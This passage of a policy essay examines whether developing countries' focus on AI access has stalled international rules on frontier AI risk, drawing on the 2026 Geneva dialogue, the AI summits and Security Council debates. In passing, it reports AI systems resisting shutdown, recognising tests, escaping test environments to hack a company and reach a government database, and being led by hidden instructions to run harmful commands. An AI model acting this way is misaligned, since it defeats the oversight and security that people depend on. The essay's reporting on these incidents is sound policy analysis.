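| Expertise | Helpful | Aid pays for people who can judge the risks for themselves |

The Geneva dialogue of July 2026 and the AI summits held outside the UN since 2023 provide some evidence on each.

### The case for putting development first

The South Centre told the Geneva meeting that discussions on AI governance would be legitimate "only if they enable the Global South to participate substantively". The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a count of 118 countries, about six in ten UN members, that take no part in the major discussions. Most of them are in the global South. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

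Supporters can also point to current harms. The panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Models also give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. A minister facing these problems this year may reasonably put them ahead of a catastrophe that experts consider possible.

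Delaying useful AI also does harm. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and has saved thousands from preventable blindness. According to the panel, this worked because an existing care network made sure patients got treatment afterwards. The example supports the South Centre's view that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion".

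The most practical argument is that a country without technical staff can't apply rules on risk. PNAI (2026), a policy network attached to the Internet Governance Forum, wanted the Geneva dialogue to help developing countries get the training and finance they need to put AI governance into practice. Experts at a workshop series described in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times* went further and said countries can't effectively govern what they lack the capacity to build.

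A country can regulate a technology it does not build. Indonesia does not build large airliners, but in March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the United States did. It had an aviation authority, and two crashes had given every regulator evidence that the plane might be unsafe. AI regulators have less expertise and less evidence. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and the panel found that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. A developing country therefore needs inspectors and evidence more than it needs its own frontier model, and inspectors cost much less.

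Some critics in developing countries reject the emphasis on access. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026), of Digital Futures Lab in India, argue that assuming more access to AI is inherently desirable hides who profits from spreading "a brittle and risky technology" and discourages people from asking whether AI works in development projects at all. They want mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines for frontier companies.

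According to IT-Online, a South African news site, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the dialogue, and governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most other groups ranked safety first. More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, so many people there probably put safety ahead of capacity building even though their governments did not. However, "safety" can mean many things in a survey like this, and people who write to the UN about AI are not a random sample.

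### Time and text in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The timetable suggests that development did not crowd out risk. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists three hours for safe, secure and trustworthy AI and two for bridging AI divides. The organisers also set aside an hour for the Scientific Panel's report. Government and stakeholder speeches took up another four and a half hours under the heading "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all", which did little to encourage warnings about risk but still allowed them.

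The organisers ran the thematic sessions two at a time. The session on capacity overlapped with the one on AI's opportunities, and safety overlapped with human rights. A small delegation with one AI specialist could therefore attend the sessions on both capacity and safety, but had to choose between safety and human rights.

Guterres named four priorities in his opening speech, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026): safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. A co-chair of the safety session recalled the next morning that he had also called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. This call was closer to a norm on frontier risk than anything in the Compact, though the meeting's official purpose was development.

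Frontier risk did less well in the meeting's written results. The dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

| Area of convergence | Capacity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI's promise for development | Countries must build capacity, "not access alone" | Opportunities must be weighed against risks |
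| Persistent divides | The whole subject, from computing power to institutions | None |
| Human rights | None | Harm to children in particular |
| International cooperation | None | None, beyond more compatible approaches to governance |

None of the four areas covers loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks or the testing of advanced models. The co-chairs linked capacity and risk only in the area on AI's promise, where they said good results depend on both. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* likewise lists divides, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation among the recurring themes.

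Crowding out does not explain this well, because an 18-page document has room for a fifth area. Civil society groups also raised the subject, asking the co-chairs to include a prohibition on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They made the request under human rights, alongside bans on mass surveillance and social scoring.

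The co-chairs were looking for subjects on which governments agreed, and almost no government objects to child protection or better training. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij identifies universality as the underlying problem, since it gives the dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to move beyond the lowest common denominator. Any meeting of 163 delegations would face this difficulty, whatever subject came first.

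Leaving frontier risk out of the summary could still do lasting damage. The next dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is meant to find common understandings and will be co-chaired by Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Diplomats who want quick results will probably start with the four areas in the summary. A government will have to argue for frontier risk in the months before the dialogue if it is to become a fifth.

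### How broad "safety" became

The opening of the safety session was the clearest sign of dilution in Geneva. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, the facilitator compared AI governance to electric plugs, which differ between countries but work with adapters. Costa Rica's Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired the session, then proposed "minimal viable interoperability". She wanted countries to have shared terms, comparable risk classifications, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages by the 2027 dialogue.

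A representative of the Indian technology company Infosys said that rules on AI are difficult to match because they can use the same term differently. Under one international standard, he said, transparency means that a developer can explain what a model does, whereas under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. His company had tried to use AI to match the rules automatically and failed. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese adviser, was more encouraging. He said his government had compared the G7's framework for advanced AI with a Southeast Asian one and found far more agreement than conflict.

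This is useful work, and some of it applies to the most dangerous systems. Bogantes Zamora wanted AI agents to have a verifiable identity and permissions that people can revoke, which would help after a loss of control. Her co-chair, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies and civil society organisations, called for precautionary action on "the most severe risks". But neither co-chair said in her opening remarks what a developer must do before releasing a dangerous model. In September, Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists.

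The Scientific Panel covered an equally broad range of subjects but was much more direct about severe harm. Of its eight main findings, four concern the concentration of AI, uneven access and the conditions for benefiting from it, and two concern misinformation and human rights. The other two, which are mainly about frontier risk, are that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them and that AI agents need a new kind of oversight.

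The panel's experts wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. They reported that AI systems in laboratories had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that some models may recognise when they are being tested. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in a United Nations statement released with the report that science can't currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". Despite its broad mandate, the panel still gave governments a plain warning five days before they met.

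The national statements were vaguer. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a comparison of the statements by three legal scholars, found very little in them about a forum that could keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. Human rights came up in the statements of the EU, Australia and Uruguay, but not in those of the G77 and China, Türkiye or Japan. The only recurring theme was access to AI and the ability to govern it, which the scholars also thought was the most likely to produce commitments.

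The focus on development only partly explains the lack of attention to frontier risk, because the rich countries of the G7 also preferred other subjects. The G7's 2026 commitments on AI were mostly about protecting children, as Tanner and colleagues report, and its other AI discussions covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. France also brought five other countries into the discussions, including India, Kenya and Brazil, but they are unlikely to have pushed frontier risk off the agenda. Politicians can agree quickly on protecting children, and the dangers to children are easier to explain to voters than a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

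### Whether rules wait for money

In Geneva, Bogantes Zamora wanted countries to be able to "sequence implementation according to their institutional capacity". That is a mild form of delay, since poorer states would accept the rules but apply them later. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups, made a broader demand that common but differentiated responsibilities be a "ground norm" of international AI governance. It based this partly on the need to make up for the damage the digital economy has done in the South.

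How much harm such exemptions would do depends on who has the duty. If developers must test frontier models before release, nearly all the work falls on companies in the United States and China, so Malawi could have a ten-year exemption without making anybody less safe. But incident reporting works only if the countries that use the models take part, and an exemption from reporting would leave gaps where regulators are weakest.

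Exemptions based on developing-country status would also be easy to exploit. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned the safety session that developers may move their work to places with weaker oversight. The United Arab Emirates belongs to the G77 and is building very large data centres, so a rule that exempted every developing country would exempt some of the world's most powerful computers. Negotiators could avoid this by basing the duty on the capability of the model or the size of the computing cluster. Most poor countries would then be exempt in practice, and negotiators would not have to define "developing country".

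Postponing binding rules on frontier risk is so far hypothetical, because none were under negotiation in Geneva. The G77 asked that support accompany principles on oversight and transparency, but endorsed the principles anyway.

### Rules as a way to keep others behind

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said that countries have the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He was defending a market for Chinese technology, but the argument appeals to governments that fear losing access to the best models. Pakistan voiced the same fear at the General Assembly in September, when it warned that pacing frontier AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

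They have some reason to worry. The Scientific Panel expects that national security considerations "will likely restrict access to the most powerful models". A restriction that keeps a hacking tool from criminals can also keep a useful product from a hospital in Karachi. Gill also acknowledged that states with little capacity may have to follow dominant frameworks that don't fit their circumstances. If the governments that write the safety rules also host the companies that profit from them, other states can't easily tell whether a rule is meant to prevent harm or to protect those companies.

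Governments can be suspicious of AI safety rules and still be willing to negotiate them. The same week, Jahangir and Hendrix report, Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called a common legal framework for AI "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention. The South Centre asked for developing countries to take part in setting "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks", a request it would be unlikely to make if it rejected safety rules as a trick. For many of these governments, a real role in drafting would probably reduce suspicion more than a larger fund would.

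### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits outside the UN are a useful comparison because they began with frontier risk and later moved towards development. Britain held the first one to identify next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

| Summit | Endorsed by | Severe risk | Development |
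|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, and the EU | Recognition of possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models | Support for capacity building |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Weapons and evasion of human oversight; plans for risk thresholds | Inclusion as one of three themes |
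| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, without the United States or Britain | A reference to earlier voluntary commitments; no thresholds | Access listed first among the priorities |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the United States and China | No concrete commitments | Main subject |

Eleven of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration belong to the G77, among them Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. They accepted a text on catastrophic harm without getting a fund or any other payment in return. The declaration also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, so governments could evidently cover both subjects in one short document without weakening either.

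Most of these countries also supported the Seoul statement six months later, which was more specific about severe risk than the Bletchley text. Ministers named chemical and biological weapons and planned to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be too great without safeguards, hoping to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The United States supported the statement, but China, the other leading AI power, did not.

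The focus changed in Paris, where the French hosts renamed the event an "action" summit and gave it a wide agenda that included jobs, the environment and public-interest AI. The thresholds did not appear in the final statement. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. Britain complained that the statement did too little on national security. India was co-chair, so a developing country shared responsibility for the agenda, but France and the United States did at least as much to move the discussion away from severe risk. Both wanted to attract investment in AI and did not need the G77 to persuade them.

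India then made access and "impact" the main subjects in New Delhi, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes. AI companies voluntarily committed to share data on how people use their models and to test the models better in more languages. In Seoul, 16 companies had promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. Testing in more languages addresses a weakness in current safeguards, but it's a different task from deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

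Experts continued to discuss frontier risk in New Delhi. At a session on global AI safety, Bengio described the rapid rise of autonomous agents to a panel that included Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Any minister who wanted the science could get it there, and again in Geneva five months later.

The number of countries endorsing the declarations roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the content on severe risk shrank. Larger numbers may have made agreement harder, but four summits are too few to tell, especially with different hosts and a new American administration halfway through. Britain also chose its guests in 2023, and nobody asked the 86 countries in New Delhi to endorse the language of Bletchley or Seoul, so it isn't known how many would have refused. Developing countries were willing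 to sign texts on catastrophic risk when the leading powers were still proposing them.

Attendance also has little value if the government with the most influence over frontier developers stays away. According to Aneja and Gupta, the United States remained outside the Geneva dialogue or at its edge. The small states that came gained a voice, but they could not question the US government.

### Exposure without control

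Poor countries can suffer from AI systems they don't control, which is the strongest objection to treating frontier risk as a rich country's concern. The Scientific Panel found that the global South is "disproportionately vulnerable" to the misuse of AI, because it has less capacity to limit the damage. Ordinary cybercrime did this kind of damage in Costa Rica in 2022, when the president declared a national emergency after criminals attacked some two dozen public bodies with ransomware. AI tools let less skilled attackers attempt such attacks on countries with fewer defenders.

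Accidents can spread in the same way. A government that relies on a foreign model for tax collection or hospital records usually can't inspect it. According to the panel, attackers who hid instructions in documentation or code got popular coding agents to carry out harmful commands up to 84 per cent of the time. A ministry that installs such an agent takes on that weakness. Safeguards designed in California may also miss local crimes, such as fraud through East African mobile payment services.

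Mandatory tests before release would therefore suit these countries, except perhaps for open-weight models, where development and safety conflict most directly. The South Centre wants governments to promote open-source AI because it lets countries adapt systems to local languages and avoid dependence on one supplier. The panel agrees that with such models, sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer can't cut off access. For the same reasons, the producer can do almost nothing to stop misuse, and others can remove the safeguards.

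A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would therefore protect developing countries but also deprive them of models they could otherwise download. Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping is most justified here. Governments could limit the loss by restricting only models that tests show to be above a set level of danger. They could also arrange preferential access and computing credits for local developers, which the panel suggests for other reasons. Developing countries would still depend more on suppliers than they do with a downloaded model, and some would reasonably refuse.

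To judge such a restriction, they need people who can test a model and decide whether the danger is real. The panel suggests national and regional AI safety institutes and secondments for regulators. A few developing countries have started. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes in 2024, and India announced its own institute in early 2025. It is still unclear whether such expertise makes governments more worried about frontier risk. A well-trained official might conclude that a particular warning is exaggerated but could explain why, which most of the 163 delegations in Geneva could not have done.

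Bogantes Zamora's proposals would help this staff before 2027. With compatible incident reports, a regulator in Dhaka could learn that a model used in local banks had failed in Nairobi the week before, and could act without waiting for the developer to explain.

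## Which states have resisted commitments on frontier risk

The clearest resistance to international controls came from the United States and Russia when the Security Council discussed frontier risk on 23 September 2026. Seven developing countries also sat on the Council and had a good opportunity to oppose an agreement. This suggests that putting development first is not the main reason governments have no agreement on frontier risk.

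### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened ministers for the first Council meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Recent incidents had made the subject hard to avoid. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's Scientific Panel had just described how a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also reports warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control.

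The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council, as did the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes their proposals. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and for fast reporting of incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), Bengio went further and called for governments to license frontier AI. No draft of the Global Digital Compact had included anything like a licence.

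France had to explain why this was a matter for the Security Council, which deals with threats to international peace and security. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can be used for peaceful or harmful ends. The Council acted on a similar concern in 2004, when it obliged every state, through Resolution 1540, to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It also invited states to help those that lacked the means to comply, but poor countries had to comply even without help.

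A Council resolution on AI could have the same structure and, unlike an Assembly resolution, could bind all 193 UN members. But France called only a briefing, so ministers gave speeches and made no decisions. Governments also disagree about whether the Council should have a role in AI governance. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, all Council members from the European Union, issued a joint statement on AI and peace that took no position on governance, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank.

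A binding Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. The G77 had seven members on the Council in September 2026: Bahrain, Colombia, DR Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Nobody proposed a resolution on frontier risk, but these seven could have blocked one as effectively as a permanent member if they had all withheld their votes, because only eight would have been left.

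### What the powers said

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, Xinhua reported. This was slightly milder than the American position a year earlier. At the Council's debate on 24 September 2025, the American representative rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He said ideological fixations endanger progress, and his examples included "so-called 'existential risks'" and "social equity", the main concerns on the two sides of the supposed bargain.

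Other American officials have been just as firm. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, offered governments "innovation sovereignty", meaning good conditions for entrepreneurs and researchers, as an alternative to global rules. President Trump has called concerns about AI risk a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to Dunya News. None of these officials complained that developing countries were asking for too much money.

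Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that people must keep control of AI, but said that each state should set its own controls. Russia also wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and to work by consensus, which would let it block the outcome. In 2025 it had warned the Council that AI would benefit advanced economies most and widen the digital divide. It has since sponsored the November 2026 draft that presented AI governance as a matter of development. A government can evidently care about the digital divide, or claim to, and oppose international controls for other reasons.

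China took nearly the opposite position to the United States. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and asked for a global framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. Xinhua reported that he wanted better regulation and emergency response for risks arising from AI itself and from its use.

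It is hard to know how much China would accept in practice. Fu did not propose a limit on what developers may build or release. He encouraged open-source AI, which could conflict with a rule against publishing the most dangerous models. He also criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology, a phrase he could also apply to a safety agreement among a few Western states. China had not joined the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risk in 2024. As long as the United States refuses global governance, China can support UN oversight with little risk of having to let inspectors into its laboratories.

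Britain and France were the permanent members that most clearly wanted rules. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that countries could get the full benefits of AI only with regulation. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that developers should not increase AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand, assess and control the risks.

### What developing countries said

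The table classifies the speeches by the Council's G77 members that news agencies and the UN quoted from the two September meetings. It also includes India, which spoke as a guest in 2025, but not other guests from developing countries, such as Fiji and Yemen.

| Speaker | Names frontier risk | Asks for capacity or access | Makes one depend on the other | Supports binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
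| Pakistan, 2026 | Yes, including calls to slow frontier AI | Yes, no exclusion from technology | Partly: a slowdown must not restrict access | Human control, in no stated legal form |
| DR Congo, 2026 | No | Yes, a role beyond that of user | No | No position, but wants a part in drafting |
| Pakistan, 2025 | Military AI only | Opposes "technological monopoly" | No | Yes, a ban on uses without meaningful human control |
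| Somalia, 2025 | "Serious risks" in general | Yes, equitable access | No | International regulation |
| Sierra Leone, 2025 | The power of a few countries and companies | No | No | A global framework to limit harm |
| Algeria, 2025 | No | Points to gaps in internet access and computing | No | No position |
| Guyana, 2025 | No | Points to the digital divide | No | No position |
| Panama, 2025 | No | Yes, equal access | No | An international regulatory framework |
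| India, 2025 | Risks in general | Yes, benefits for all | No | Standards |

None of the nine speeches made agreement on limits depend on aid. Pakistan came closest in 2026, when its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, gave the Council the warning about gatekeeping that Jahangir and Hendrix report. His condition concerned access and did not mention money. Dar also wanted to keep AI out of the arms race, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). He backed a Chinese-led initiative for AI cooperation, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

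Four of the nine speeches asked for international rules or prohibitions, going beyond standards or general principles. allAfrica's *Somali President Urges Global AI Regulations At UN Security Council Debate* reported that Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, wanted urgent regulation and fair access. He also warned of "digital colonialism". APP's *At United Nations, Pakistan pushes for UN Charter's oversight of Artificial Intelligence* reported that Pakistan's defence minister said states should prohibit applications "without meaningful human control". He had just described the use of autonomous munitions in that year's fighting between India and Pakistan, so he was thinking more of weapons than of a commercial model that escapes its developer.

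Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said that Africa had suffered after every critical invention, and gave gunpowder as an example. He wanted a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and companies could do with so much power. He was arguing for restraints on the frontier states, and he did not ask for anything in return for accepting them. Algeria's minister combined the same distrust with a demand for development. He said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity, and that it refuses to be a "lab rat" for new technologies.

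India took a milder position. Sibi George, a senior diplomat, recalled his prime minister's support for standards that "address risks" and for benefits that everyone can share (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). Most governments could accept that statement, including several that would reject licensing for frontier models.

For the 2026 meeting, the table covers only two of the seven G77 members on the Council, and a refusal by one of the other five would change the result. The UN's summary of the three-hour 2025 debate gives most speakers a line or two, so it may leave out a condition that a speaker set. The speeches also contain little about loss of control or the testing of advanced models. They support the claim that developing countries accept international limits in principle, but not that these countries have made frontier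 risk a priority.

At the Council in 2025, Guterres reversed the usual order of subjects. He put human control over the use of force first and the AI capacity gap last of four priorities, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Developing countries did not object to this order in the speeches that the UN summarised.

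Pakistan returned to the subject at another Council debate on 24 November 2026, asking for guardrails against an AI arms race and for human control of nuclear decisions, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). At the same meeting, Guterres asked for more than any bloc of states had proposed. He called for credible, independent oversight of AI risks and said AI makers should be as accountable as makers of aircraft and medicines, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

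### The General Debate and the red lines

World leaders also discussed AI in the General Debate, the annual series of speeches to the Assembly. In September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, compared with five in 2022. The count shows how fast the subject spread, but it doesn't separate praise for AI in schools from fear of losing control of it.

Jahangir and Hendrix give a better idea of what governments wanted. They summarise the positions of eight G77 members, including the one Pakistan took in the Council, though they picked notable speeches rather than a representative sample. Only Nigeria and Argentina resisted an approach that starts from risk. Nigeria is still the best evidence that concern for development can turn into opposition to safety rules. Its vice-president accepted that people could use AI "to wage war", but weighed that danger against AI's benefits for health care,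 education and farming. Argentina objected out of a belief in free markets.

Some rich countries put development first too. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit at which ministers planned thresholds for severe risk, but in 2026 its president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society" and a hub to spread the benefits of AI. Japan's prime minister pointed to the voluntary code of conduct her country had already developed with others. Britain was more ambitious and said it would seek a single set of global principles and standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

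The main initiative on frontier risk was Finland and Norway's call for testing, which also asked governments to explore an international institution. 22 leaders supported the call at its launch. About 60 UN members are outside the G77, so most of those countries had not signed, even if all 22 leaders came from that group. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) contrasted the leaders who wanted safeguards with the American president.

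A campaign for stricter limits, called "red lines", has asked states to ban certain uses or behaviours of AI outright, whatever their benefits. Bengio told the Council in September 2025 that he and 200 others, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had backed such bans that week. The campaign's examples included giving AI control over nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without permission. It wanted governments to agree on the bans by the end of 2026.

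The campaign started without government backing, as its signatories were individuals and organisations. Some governments have separately supported particular bans. Pakistan's demand to prohibit uses without human control, made two days after the campaign's launch, was in effect a red line, and Guterres has long wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons that work without human control. But with the deadline a few weeks away, states have no general agreement. It is hard to blame the G77 for that, since no government has put a list of red lines to a vote.

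### Whether the frontier powers need anyone else

In the autumn of 2026, the United States and China made what Joris de Mooij calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. Agreements about incidents usually cover how the parties warn each other and avoid escalation, without limiting what they build. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships that meet at close quarters and on regular meetings to discuss complaints, but neither navy had to give up any ships. Presidents Biden and Xi had also made a narrow commitment on AI in November 2024, when they affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

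Neither deal needed the consent of developing countries. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so they could also cover most frontier training with a joint rule on testing. Offering aid to countries such as Malawi would not make that rule more effective in the United States or China.

If the two powers stopped there, without other countries' consent, they would still find it harder to get help with enforcement. An investigation of a stolen model may need server logs from Karachi or an arrest in Kinshasa. Officials there might cooperate anyway, out of self-interest or under pressure, but they would have less reason to if they saw the rule as a way for two rich rivals to keep the best models to themselves. Fu's remark about "small circles" shows how easily a government could make that case, although China would belong to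 the circle in this instance.

The deal would also have limited reach over open-weight models. Washington and Beijing could stop their own companies from publishing dangerous new ones, which would matter a great deal because most of the leading open models come from China. But they would still depend on regulators and police in other countries to deal with copies people have already downloaded.

Data centres raise a different problem, which also arises in shipping. Panama and Liberia, both Council members in 2026, register roughly a third of the world's merchant fleet by capacity, partly because they offer shipowners low taxes and convenient rules. Standards for ships work only if such countries adopt them. An AI company that disliked a US–China rule could likewise look for a country with rules it preferred, but it would need enormous amounts of electricity and processors that the United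 States can refuse to license. Moving is therefore difficult for now, but it will become easier if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

A few countries, such as India and the Gulf states, therefore have a real role, but the G77 as a whole has no veto. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how the two levels might fit together. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and other states then obtained stronger wording on peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament. The General Assembly commended the treaty in June 1968, by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions. The superpowers needed the other states because many of them could in time have built a bomb. Very few countries could train a frontier model today, so developing countries would have less to bargain with when seeking changes to a draft the leading powers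 had already agreed.

### Why there is no frontier agreement

The lack of an agreement could be due to American refusal, rivalry with China, the interests of AI companies, scientific disagreement or the emphasis on development. Some of these explanations fit the record poorly, but several overlap.

The case for blaming American refusal is the most direct, because officials have stated it repeatedly and the United States could veto any binding text in the Council. The timing also fits. The United States endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and led the first Assembly resolution, then changed course after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and texts on severe risk became weaker. Developing countries' demand for capacity can't easily explain that change, because they made it throughout the period from 2023 to 2026. But the Biden administration had also relied on voluntary commitments,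 and nobody proposed a binding frontier norm in the Compact talks while it was in office. American refusal therefore explains why the texts weakened after 2024 better than it explains why governments had agreed to so little before.

Rivalry may explain the refusal. A government that believes it is in a race will not slow down unless it can check that its competitor has done the same, and Bengio told the Council in 2025 that the technology for such checks still needed work. This would explain the content of the deal on incidents, since neither side loses its lead by sharing a warning. Yet Trump's talk of a hoax suggests that he might reject limits even if China accepted inspections. American reluctance is also older than the AI race. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, partly to protect company secrets. Nobody has publicly offered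 Washington a verifiable deal with China on frontier models, so it's impossible to tell how much of its refusal depends on the rivalry.

The heads of AI companies pleaded with the UN to set controls, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), and Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. A company risks little by supporting controls at the UN while its own government opposes global rules. Common standards might even save it money, and licences could keep out smaller competitors. At home, the industry is divided over regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to fund a political group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI regulation, while Anthropic has supported some American safety laws. It is hard to tell from companies' public statements which rules they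 would fight in private.

Scientific disagreement is a weaker explanation for the refusal itself. The four experts and executives who briefed the Council represented different interests, but all told ministers that rapid progress brings risks. Governments have also acted before scientists were certain. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, months before an expert panel firmly linked ozone loss to CFCs. But they could measure CFCs, and researchers still cannot agree on how to tell when a model is too dangerous to release. That probably helps explain why the thresholds planned in Seoul never appeared, but not why a government would oppose looking for them.

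The evidence is weakest for the emphasis on development as the main cause. Eleven G77 members endorsed the Bletchley text without payment, several asked the Security Council for international rules, and the loudest objections came from a country that wants no development aid. The emphasis on development may still have shaped the agenda by making other subjects easier to agree on in Geneva and New Delhi. Nigeria's speech also suggests that some governments would resist a norm they thought would slow their access to AI.

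Even so, developing countries have never had to accept or reject a frontier norm, because neither Russia's draft of November 2026 nor the Council's meetings offered them one. If the United States changed its mind, developing countries' demands for money and access might quickly become the main obstacle, as happened with the pandemic treaty once states had agreed on most of the text. A short Council draft on AI-assisted biological weapons would be a fair test, because Washington would have to decide whether to veto it and the G77 members on the Council would have to say what, if anything, they wanted in return for their votes.

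## Proposals to tie AI access to safety commitments

No government has publicly offered developing countries AI technology in return for accepting rules on frontier risk. Since 2023, researchers have designed several versions of that offer. These proposals include details missing from UN texts, such as who checks compliance and what a state loses if it breaks the rules.

### What states could share

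*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to what AI produces. States or companies could share the resources for building AI (such as processors, data and training), access to finished systems, or part of the money made from AI.

The form of support affects how much power each side has over the other. A supplier can cut off an online model in minutes, but it can't easily recover processors that are already in another country or cash that a government has spent. Suppliers therefore prefer to provide online access, while recipients prefer processors or cash because they can plan around support that is hard to take away.

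A government could offer any of these benefits only to countries that join an international safety agreement. Every state gains if all follow common standards, but each is tempted to ignore them to help its own industry, and Dennis and colleagues see conditional access as a way round this problem. They list safety as only one motive for sharing, alongside economic growth and technological independence. They don't recommend a particular exchange, but suggest that the UN's Global Dialogue could discuss one. When the Dialogue met in Geneva in 2026, the organisers put capacity and safety in separate sessions.

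The idea of rewarding members of a safety treaty is older. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a single international laboratory for advanced AI, a ban on such work elsewhere, and a way to distribute the benefits among member states. A later essay, *Sharing the AI Windfall*, considered a narrower offer that the United States could make alone, including money and monitored access to companies' private frontier models. Such an offer would be much easier to start because it needs no international laboratory, but recipients would depend on one government's goodwill.

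### Certification backed by trade

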